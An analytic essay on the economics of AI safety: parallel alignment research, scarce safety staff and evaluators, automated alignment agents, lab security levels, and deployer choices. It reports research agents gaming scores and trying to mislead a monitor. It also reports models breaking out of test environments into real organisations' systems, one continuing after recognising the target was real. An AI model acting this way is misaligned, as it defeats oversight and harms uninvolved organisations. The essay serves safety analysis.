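Repeating a known training recipe resembles the case of p = 0.9. OpenAI's o1 and its imitators showed that reasoning models were possible, so no further attempt was needed to establish that. Another laboratory might still offer a lower price or a different product, but it adds little to the chance that the technology will exist.

Untested approaches to alignment, or to a model's architecture (its basic network design), are closer to p = 0.5, though nobody has measured these probabilities and some may be much lower. The theory supports trying several approaches if they differ. Two teams that both look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning will both fail if that reasoning stops reflecting what the model does, but a team that studies the model's internal calculations might still succeed.

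Nelson's advice to start cheaply is harder to follow for alignment than for aircraft. A laboratory can test an alignment method on a small model at modest cost, but the method may fail on a much more capable one. If small trials do not predict which methods will work on more capable models, a laboratory that keeps only the methods that did best in those trials may discard the one it needs.

The case for parallel research also depends on urgency. If slower capability research gives safety knowledge time to build up, there is less reason to spend extra on speed and more reason to try new capability methods one after another. Alignment research is more urgent because capabilities advance while it is delayed, so parallel work is easier to justify for alignment than for capabilities.

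Parallel research does not require separate companies. One developer could test several alignment methods on the same base model, just as one government pursued several routes to the atomic bomb. It could also choose more varied projects than competitors would, since it would gain from any success. But its managers may favour one broad approach, and Scherer warns that an organisation with such a preference will run more similar projects. Independent laboratories protect against one management overlooking a good approach, but only if the others do not overlook it too.

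### The best result and protection against failure

In the classic theory, the losing designs are no longer needed once the winner is clear. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes pursuing two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible, so that the project has better information, more options or a hedge against a bad outcome. The hedge protects against choosing the wrong design, but not against a fault that appears years after everyone has adopted the chosen one.

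Protection against failure depends on differences between systems that all stay in use. Suppose two AI lineages both work well enough to sell, but each has a 10% chance of a serious hidden failure over some period. A harm worth 100 occurs only if both fail. If their failures share one fate with probability c and are otherwise independent, the chance that both fail is

0.1c + 0.01(1 − c).

With one lineage, the expected harm is 10. Adding a near-copy (c = 0.9) reduces it only to 9.1, while adding a more distinct lineage (c = 0.2) reduces it to 2.8. A buyer who wants only the best model might choose the near-copy for its slightly higher score, but a buyer who wants protection should accept a lower score from the more distinct model, as long as it can still do the work.

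In the same example, a second project can be good insurance even when it is a poor research investment. At p = 0.9, it adds only 0.9 to the expected value of the research, because the first project will probably succeed. But once both have succeeded, keeping the distinct second lineage in use reduces expected harm by 7.2. This applies to harms that occur only if every system fails. If one system's failure is enough to cause the harm, keeping the second in use adds danger.

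Keeping extra lineages as insurance also costs more than maintaining a research portfolio. The Air Force could stop paying for a rejected fighter after its $10 million prototype, whereas a reserve lineage has to stay good enough to replace the leader, which costs billions of dollars a year. Nelson's argument that parallel work can save money depends on dropping most of it early. A government that keeps the extra lineages gives up that saving, so it has to justify the continuing cost by the failures they could prevent.

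## Dividing safety researchers, safety compute and outside evaluators

A lineage that stays in service needs people who can tell whether it is safe, and more funding does not quickly increase their number. For every lineage, laboratories have to test each new model, monitor it in use, attack it to find its weaknesses (red-teaming) and respond when something goes wrong. Other safety work yields general knowledge, such as a training method that makes any model less likely to deceive its users. If researchers publish it, every developer can apply it. Adding a lineage therefore increases the need for testing and monitoring but not for general research, so when specialists are scarce, laboratories are likely to move them out of general research.

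Some work falls between the two. A laboratory can use a rival's published test, for instance, but its own staff must still run it and interpret the results.

### How far 300 specialists would go

Suppose the field has 300 specialists and each laboratory needs 40 of them to test and monitor its own models. With n laboratories, 300 − 40n people remain for general research, which leaves 260 with one laboratory, 180 with three and 60 with six. Eight laboratories would need 320 specialists, more than the field has. Adding a second laboratory reduces the number of general researchers by 15%, and adding a sixth reduces it by 40%.

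This estimate is too pessimistic if new laboratories draw new people into the field. If half of each additional laboratory's 40 specialists come from outside the field, general research keeps 220 people with three laboratories and 160 with six. If all of them do, adding laboratories takes nobody away from general research. In the short run, though, a new laboratory will probably hire mostly from its rivals.

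When the number of researchers falls, their results may fall by a smaller percentage. In Jones and Williams' formula for duplicated research, with λ at 0.5, cutting general research from 260 people to 180 reduces its results by 17%, and cutting it to 60 reduces them by 52%.

How much each laboratory can use also depends on what its rivals publish. The table counts a laboratory's own general researchers in full and its rivals' researchers only to the extent that they publish, assuming that the laboratories are of equal size:

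| Laboratories | General researchers in total | Usable by each if all publish everything | Usable by each if all publish half | Usable by each if nobody publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| 3 | 180 | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 35 | 10 |

With three laboratories, repeated testing takes 80 people away from general research. Complete secrecy would deprive each laboratory of the work of another 120 people, so secrecy can do more damage than duplication.

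In practice, AI developers share some safety-relevant work and withhold some. In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI developers by a non-profit organisation, OpenAI pointed to a blog where it shares alignment research in progress. But competition also keeps useful evidence private. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason that a laboratory without rivals would not have.

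Separate laboratories may still try ideas that one management team would overlook. But a laboratory with 60 general researchers can pursue fewer approaches than one with 260, and a laboratory with ten may manage only one or two. Variety is therefore a better reason to add a second or third laboratory than to add a sixth.

### Missing figures on staff and computing

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* provides the best available count, a rough estimate that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Its author partly inferred team sizes from research agendas and published work. When a reader questioned the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the author conceded that they might be underestimates, since both companies had been growing rapidly.

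There is no comparable count for 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, compared with more than 20,000 working on AGI. The field is unlikely to have shrunk by two thirds in a year, so the film probably uses a narrower definition.

Developers could publish the size of their safety teams but mostly do not. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff their safety teams had, Z.ai answered "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams without giving numbers. The example's figure of 40 specialists per laboratory is therefore an assumption that outsiders cannot check.

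Less is known about the share of computing power that goes to safety, and the institute's survey had no question about it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. At $200 million a year, Anthropic's part would equal 1% to 2% of its estimated 2026 spending on computing for research, training and internal use. This is a minimum for one commitment, so the true share for safety could be much higher, though some of the money may pay for staff instead of computing.

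OpenAI gives a more concrete figure. It estimated that new monitoring added about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, though this covers only one safeguard. Gan's 5% for safety research is a modeling assumption. None of these figures shows whether more lineages would leave less compute for safety.

### Safety grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026 show that safety practices differ widely between developers. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and existential safety (plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control). Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

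| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
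| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The top three average 2.32, and the other six average 0.75. The top three also build the strongest models, so a government that paid to help a fourth or fifth lineage match their ability could not assume that the lineage's safety practices would also match.

The grades partly measure openness. The four lowest-scoring developers are the four that did not answer the survey, and some may do more safety work than they disclose. The grades also do not show that a shortage of specialists causes poor practice. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but xAI is part of a company rich enough to hire one, so its managers' priorities are a likelier explanation than a shortage.

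If the weaker laboratories will exist anyway, dividing specialists more evenly might reduce the total danger. Ten testers would probably find more problems at a laboratory that has none than at one that already has a hundred. But the strongest models can usually do the most damage, so moving people away from the leading laboratories would be risky.

### Outside evaluators as a shared resource

Several developers rely on the same outside evaluators. The best known include two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and two research organisations, METR and Apollo Research. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta said Apollo had tested their leading models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic said the same of UK AISI. Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests before release.

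At least seven outside organisations, including both government bodies, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but METR did not test it directly. OpenAI said METR had limited capacity and was prioritising a longer assessment that the two were already working on together. At least one evaluator is therefore already turning down work on leading models.

The tests that do take place are short. Two companies reported the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before release, and both chose "more than two weeks" rather than the options for more than three or five weeks. The survey covered only one model per company, so it does not show how many models each evaluator tests in a year.

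Some evaluation work is useful mainly to the company being evaluated. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Other companies may learn from the methods, but someone would have to attack their monitoring systems separately.

The embedded evaluators that companies pledged in September 2026 would need much more time, because they work inside a laboratory. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

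OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will start with OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will spend six weeks on the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings.

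These arrangements fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Fulfilling the original pledge would therefore take more people than the pilots do.

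Even the pilots would be hard to repeat at every laboratory. A team of six working for four months does two person-years of work. Keeping one such team at each laboratory all year would take 18 evaluators for three laboratories and 60 for ten. With two teams each, ten laboratories would need 120 evaluators, a fifth of the estimated number of technical safety researchers in 2025. Teams of six may also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would use most of their capacity keeping up with a laboratory's documents.

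Rivalry makes evaluators harder to share. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that laboratories fear embedded staff could take secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would bar embedded evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols. If each placement lasted four months, a two-month cooling-off period between placements would reduce the number an evaluator could complete in a year from three to two. Such rules would also make it harder for one person to compare safeguards at different laboratories.

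Evaluators' capacity can also conflict with their independence. METR accepts free access to models but no payment for its risk assessments, so more demand from laboratories does not automatically fund more METR staff. Anthropic is paying Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and a large consulting firm can expand faster. But Accenture and Anthropic already have a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and financial independence among the things evaluators need, and applying both requirements more strictly leaves a laboratory with fewer candidates.

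More evaluators would not remove the limits of evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere. Laboratories could all share better tests, so an evaluator who spends every month testing another company's model may be neglecting work that would help all of them.

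### Alignment research by AI agents

AI agents could reduce the shortage of people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

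For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to a monitor, another copy of Claude. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents could read one another's results, but they could not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

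The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. With two tests, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives 30%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

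For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. After 6.4 hours on average, the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, because only they could learn from failed attempts. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably inflated it.

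The agents still cost far less than the human researchers, at about $4 an hour each to run compared with $150. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of computing for training.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found a set of about 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That result covers only the ten failures in the study.

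The researchers first published their work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits their own cautions. The agents need a test to improve against, so they cannot work on a failure that nobody has noticed or measured. Good scores may not predict behaviour in real use, and the researchers did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also warn that failures that appear only over days of work would take much longer to study than those a 30-minute training run can address.

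The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the study reports as successes came from a cheating attempt. A more determined agent might hide its cheating better.

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research relies on judgements that people find hard to check. Automated research could therefore produce a convincing safety case containing a serious error, even if the agents were not attempting sabotage. People would still have to do, or at least check, any work that has no reliable test.

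Automating routine repairs, though, could greatly reduce the staff that extra lineages require. If each laboratory in the example needed 20 specialists instead of 40, six laboratories would leave 180 of the 300 for general research, as many as three laboratories leave now. Smaller developers could benefit too, because Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent, also released, that reduces known safety failures with little human help.

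Laboratories that all use the same automated researcher may become more alike. When Claude proposed methods for sycophancy, 98% of them used one published technique, and 95% of its methods for power seeking used the same general type of training. Any fault left by such training could then appear in every lineage. Using agents from different lineages would reduce this risk, which gives laboratories another reason to keep more than one lineage near the frontier.

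## Keeping every laboratory secure

Laboratories can share safety research and even evaluators, but each has to guard its own models. Every added laboratory is therefore another place from which a model could be stolen or a dangerous one could escape. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Each developer had at least one case that began with a mistake at the same outside testing firm.

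### Why one breach is enough

A thief who copies a model's weights gets most of what its developer paid for. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, notes that the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time. The thief can also ignore the developer's restrictions. Rival laboratories' models might help people defend themselves, for example by finding software flaws before the stolen model does, but they cannot recover the stolen copy, however many sound lineages there are.

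A model that escapes its test environment can also cause harm even if this happens at only one laboratory. Developers often switch off safeguards in hacking tests to measure what the model itself can do. If the model then reaches the internet, it may attack organisations that have never dealt with the laboratory.

Some lineages add little to the risk of theft. Mistral publishes the weights of its flagship model, so nobody needs to steal them. A thief also gains little from a secret model that is no better than a free one. The risk therefore grows mainly with the number of laboratories whose models are both secret and close to the frontier. However, publishing a dangerous model would be at least as harmful as losing it to a thief.

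### The chance of at least one breach

Suppose each of n laboratories has a probability p of a breach in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses a p of 5%, which is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure.

| Laboratories | At least one breach in a year | At least one breach in five years | Yearly risk per laboratory that keeps the yearly total at 5% |
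|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 54% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 26% | 79% | 0.85% |

Six laboratories would each have to cut their risk to about a sixth of a single laboratory's to keep the total risk the same.

Laboratories are unlikely to be equally secure. If five laboratories each have a 2% risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 10%. Adding a sixth with a 15% risk raises this to 23%. Halving the risk at the sixth laboratory would lower the total to 16%, while halving it at all five of the others would lower it only to 19%.

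Breaches are correlated if laboratories share a supplier. Suppose six laboratories each have a 5% risk of a breach, but 3 percentage points of that come from a flaw in shared software that would expose them all at once. The chance of at least one breach is then 14%, compared with 26% if the risks were independent, because many of the breaches coincide. But the chance that all six are breached together rises from almost nothing to 3%. One breach can also make others more or less likely. A stolen model that is good at hacking could help the thief break into other laboratories, while news of the theft could prompt those laboratories to fix the same weakness.

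The formula also assumes that each new laboratory attracts attacks of its own. Ten attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, give a total risk of about 5% whether the attackers target one laboratory or five. If each of the five attracts ten attempts, the total risk is 22%.

### The lowest dike

Economists have studied systems that are only as strong as their weakest member. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds a dike along their own piece of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so its height determines how well everyone is protected. Residents have some reason to do their part, because anyone who builds low floods their own land too, but nobody gains from building higher than the lowest of their neighbours' dikes.

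*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) examines computer systems whose reliability depends on their members' efforts. When reliability depends on the weakest member, it is set by the member with the least to gain from effort relative to its cost, and it falls as the system gains members.

The weakest laboratory would probably be a newcomer with few customers to lose and a security team to build from nothing. The strict version of the theory applies to a thief who knows which laboratory is weakest and would accept any frontier model. Extra security at the other laboratories does nothing to protect the public from that thief. Real thieves may misjudge which laboratory is weakest or want a particular developer's model, so improvements at the stronger laboratories still help somewhat, as they did in the example with six. Laboratories also have commercial reasons to guard their weights,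 whatever other laboratories do.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a laboratory should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels before it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main demands | Cost to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Commercial security products, multifactor login, basic staff training | Modest, as cloud providers supply much of the protection |
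| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews | Thorough use of the industry's best practice |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tight limits on who can use the weights, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security | Monitoring of staff and of the whole supply chain |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers | Much less convenience and productivity, and possibly redesigned data centres |
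| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers | New research, and probably help from national security agencies |

RAND notes that cost and effort rise steeply with each security level, and in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. The experts it consulted disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

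Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted more detailed requirements for the top level. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A laboratory would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections and keep each set of systems that handle the weights in a single building. That could make it infeasible to train one model across distant data centres. The draft is meant to let laboratories reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch to it within six months of deciding to.

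Chipmakers could build the necessary security features into their processors once and sell them to every laboratory. But each laboratory would still need its own secure buildings, guards and vetted staff, so those costs would grow with the number of lineages.

### Where laboratories stand

Developers say little about which security level they have reached, so outsiders have to estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which covers events up to at least April 2026, puts frontier developers at about SL3, enough to stop criminals and insiders but not capable states. An earlier essay, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible. The difference may reflect improved security or a more generous reading of the levels.

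Security may be even weaker at smaller laboratories. Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) that it was "far lower" at laboratories other than giants such as Google and Microsoft. This is one person's judgement from two years ago, but it fits Varian's reasoning about members for whom protection is expensive.

Each laboratory also has its own weaknesses. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights and warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, on the day in April 2026 when Anthropic began its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, unauthorised users reportedly reached the model through a contractor's access. Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than copying its weights, but the episode shows how access through a partner can bypass a developer's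 own precautions.

That same month, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. Most teams met their targets by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent three months on this, at an assumed $500,000 each per year, their time cost about $19 million. That is far less than the billions of dollars a frontier lineage costs each year, though the delayed products may have cost more than the engineers' time. A small developer might not have 150 engineers to move.

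### Break-ins during tests

In its security work, Anthropic almost entirely overlooked the tests that outside firms run on its models. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found the problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations.

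Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered later cases from tests at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Irregular, a private firm that tests models' hacking abilities. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's account of the Irregular case, and CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would review its procedures for outside testing. Google's disclosure came last, as Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* gives Google's statement.

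| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer and tester | Consequence | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI, in its own test | Models entered Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI investigated with Hugging Face and reported the software flaw to its supplier | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic, with Irregular | Models entered three organisations' systems and reached several hundred rows of one's data; harmful code ran on 15 outside systems | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and contacted the organisations | Anthropic |
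| 4 August | OpenAI, with Irregular | A model broke into a real website that it took for part of the test | OpenAI promised to review outside testing | Willison, CyberScoop |
| 4 August | Anthropic and OpenAI, with the UK institute | Models took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 | The institute contained the activity about an hour after detecting it and helped to notify those affected | Axios, OpenAI |
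| August | Meta, with Irregular | A model broke into a real outside service | Irregular corrected its tests | Constantin, Republic World |
| 18 September | Google, with Irregular | In May, Gemini entered three companies' systems, then stopped | Google made sure the companies knew, and Irregular changed its testing | Republic World |

Anthropic paused some of its work and asked outside testers to keep hacking tests off the internet by default, tell models exactly what they may attack, and watch the tests as they run.

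None of these cases involved the theft of weights, so they provide little evidence of how likely such a theft is. Anthropic reports that no Claude model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. Its prompts had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. OpenAI's models, by contrast, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave a sealed environment before they reached Hugging Face.

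The cases show how rare events add up. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. Suppose a laboratory makes 5,000 runs before releasing a model, each with a one-in-20,000 chance of a break-in. The chance of at least one break-in is then 22%. If six laboratories do the same, the chance of at least one break-in among them is 78%.

### One testing firm, four developers

Four developers trained their models separately, yet all four had a break-in through Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that a fictional company in one of its tests had the same name as a real website, and that the test machines had internet access by mistake. Independent training could not prevent this because the fault was in the test, not the models. Constantin argues that the episode is therefore mainly about managing a supplier, and much less about four laboratories losing control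 of their models.

Irregular treats the disclosures as one issue rather than separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that incidents can share a root cause and still be separate. Anthropic's account supports his objection, since its three cases came from three different test scenarios and the confusion over a name arose in only one of them. The break-ins at Hugging Face and in the UK institute's tests did not involve Irregular.

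The models also behaved differently once they were outside. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, but a newer Anthropic research model stopped, and Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. A shared mistake can therefore start several incidents, but each model's training affects how far those incidents go. There are too few cases to rank the lineages, and the difference between the two Claude models shows that behaviour can also vary within a lineage.

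Irregular was a reasonable choice of tester. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, helped write RAND's 2024 report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Using more testing firms would make the developers less dependent on any one of them, but it would also put unreleased models, often with their safeguards off, in more places that need securing.

Having several laboratories did help uncover the problem. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search on 23 July, and Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later and Google by the end of the month. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. If Anthropic had not learned from a rival's failure, the faulty tests might have continued longer.

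### One guarded project or several

Merging the frontier laboratories into one heavily guarded project would leave fewer places to defend. In their Forethought note on merging Western projects, Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and closer access to government protection. They still doubt that it would be safer overall.

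A merged project would be a more valuable target, so it might attract stronger attacks. If three laboratories each have a 5% risk of theft, merging them would make a theft more likely only if the merged project's risk exceeded 14%. That could happen if attackers concentrate on it. By RAND's definitions, the leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, enough to attack six laboratories. But the most capable states mount only a handful of top-priority operations, which they might have to divide among several laboratories but would probably all direct at a single project.

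The theft of a single model built with pooled resources could also do more harm. If that model would be three times as harmful when stolen as each of three lesser models, a 5% risk of its theft would be about as bad as a 14% risk of losing one of the three.

Hadshar and Davidson add that attacks might begin earlier, leaving the project less time to set up its defences. The isolated buildings and new chips that SL5 requires take years to prepare. Pooled computing power could leave even less time by bringing dangerous capabilities sooner.

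Merging projects may not reduce the attack surface (the points at which an attacker could get in) much either. It reduces the number of security systems, but the number of employees and buildings depends on total size. A project as large as the separate ones combined could therefore have nearly as much attack surface as they did, and Hadshar and Davidson note that a still larger one could have more. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that employees matter especially for trade secrets, because the methods behind AI systems exist in people's heads as well as in files, and a brief conversation can reveal some of them. Moving the same researchers to one employer does not reduce the number who could reveal these methods.

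Governments could also secure several projects by providing protection or requiring it. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the US government could not do this, though they say they are not security experts. Sharing research and standards between projects would lower the cost, but each site would still add to it. The US government could not secure laboratories in China or merge them with American ones, so combining the Western projects would still leave more than one target worldwide.

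Hadshar and Davidson think that a merged project's weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder, and they do not know which effect is larger. They expect merging to protect models better against less capable groups than against China, which has both the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

Separate developers could also train their lineages in one shared, heavily guarded facility. Suppose the facility has a 1% yearly risk of a breach that exposes all six of its lineages, while six separate sites would have a 2% risk each. Sharing would then cut the yearly chance that at least one model is stolen from about 11% to 1%. But an intruder there could also sabotage or shut down all six lineages at once, leaving no sound lineage to expose the sabotage or take over the work.

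## How a crowded market affects which models deployers choose

The harm a faulty lineage can do depends partly on how many deployers use it. When more developers compete, deployers have more models to choose from, and to save money, some pick one that is weaker or less thoroughly tested than the leading developers' models. Many American companies did so in 2026. Those that explained their choice mostly seem to have wanted a model good enough for a particular job. But they could learn little about its rare failures, and they had little commercial reason to care about failures that hurt other people.

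### What buyers can see

A deployer can look up a model's price, speed and benchmark scores in minutes. But it has to run its own trials to learn how often the model will leak a customer's data or obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email, because these failures are rare and depend on how the deployer uses the model.

Suppose a careful seller charges $30 for a thousand requests, and its model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 requests. A hasty seller charges $20, but its model makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 requests. If each mistake costs the deployer $50, a thousand requests cost an average of $35 in total with the careful seller and $70 with the hasty one. But if the deployer tries each model on 500 requests, there is a 58% chance that neither makes a serious mistake, in which case the hasty seller's model looks just as good and a third cheaper.

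If the testing budget stays the same, comparing more models makes the trial of each one less informative. The table is for a hypothetical deployer that can run 3,000 trial requests and divides them equally among the models.

| Candidates | Trial requests for each | Chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 6 | 500 | 39% |
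| 10 | 300 | 26% |

If all ten candidates have the fault, at least one will almost certainly get through its trial without showing it. A deployer can do better by using price and benchmark scores to pick two finalists and testing only those, which gives a 78% chance of seeing the fault in each. However, the shortlist then favours sellers who do well on these public measures.

Developers have less reason to run safety tests when they cannot easily show customers the benefit. A developer who spends another month on testing pays for the tests and loses a month of sales, while a rival who skips them can release earlier or charge less. Reputation corrects this only after failures have happened and customers have traced them to the model.

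### Weaker models, less-tested models and second suppliers

Poor testing is a more worrying reason for a model's low price than weaker capability. A deployer sees a weaker model's extra errors on ordinary tasks every day and can weigh them against the lower price. A less-tested model may be as capable as the leading developer's and still have dangerous faults that the deployer cannot take into account, because nobody has looked for them.

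A deployer may also add a second supplier with a worse model purely for diversity. Suppose its main model gets 2% of tasks wrong and the second gets 5% wrong. If the deployer sends a fifth of its tasks to the second model to keep it ready for use, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 2.6%, which is 6,000 extra errors on a million tasks a year. If both models can read customers' records, an attacker needs to manipulate only the more vulnerable one.

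The deployer could instead have the second model check the first and ask a person to settle disagreements. This avoids the extra errors, but the deployer pays for two models on every task.

### A looser safety standard for newcomers

A newcomer may enter the market more easily if it faces a looser safety standard than an established company. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, model this with two companies that choose, for each training example, whether to teach their model the most useful answer or the safest one. The established company attracts more scrutiny from regulators and the public, so it has to teach some safe answers to protect its reputation. Users choose the model that performs better.

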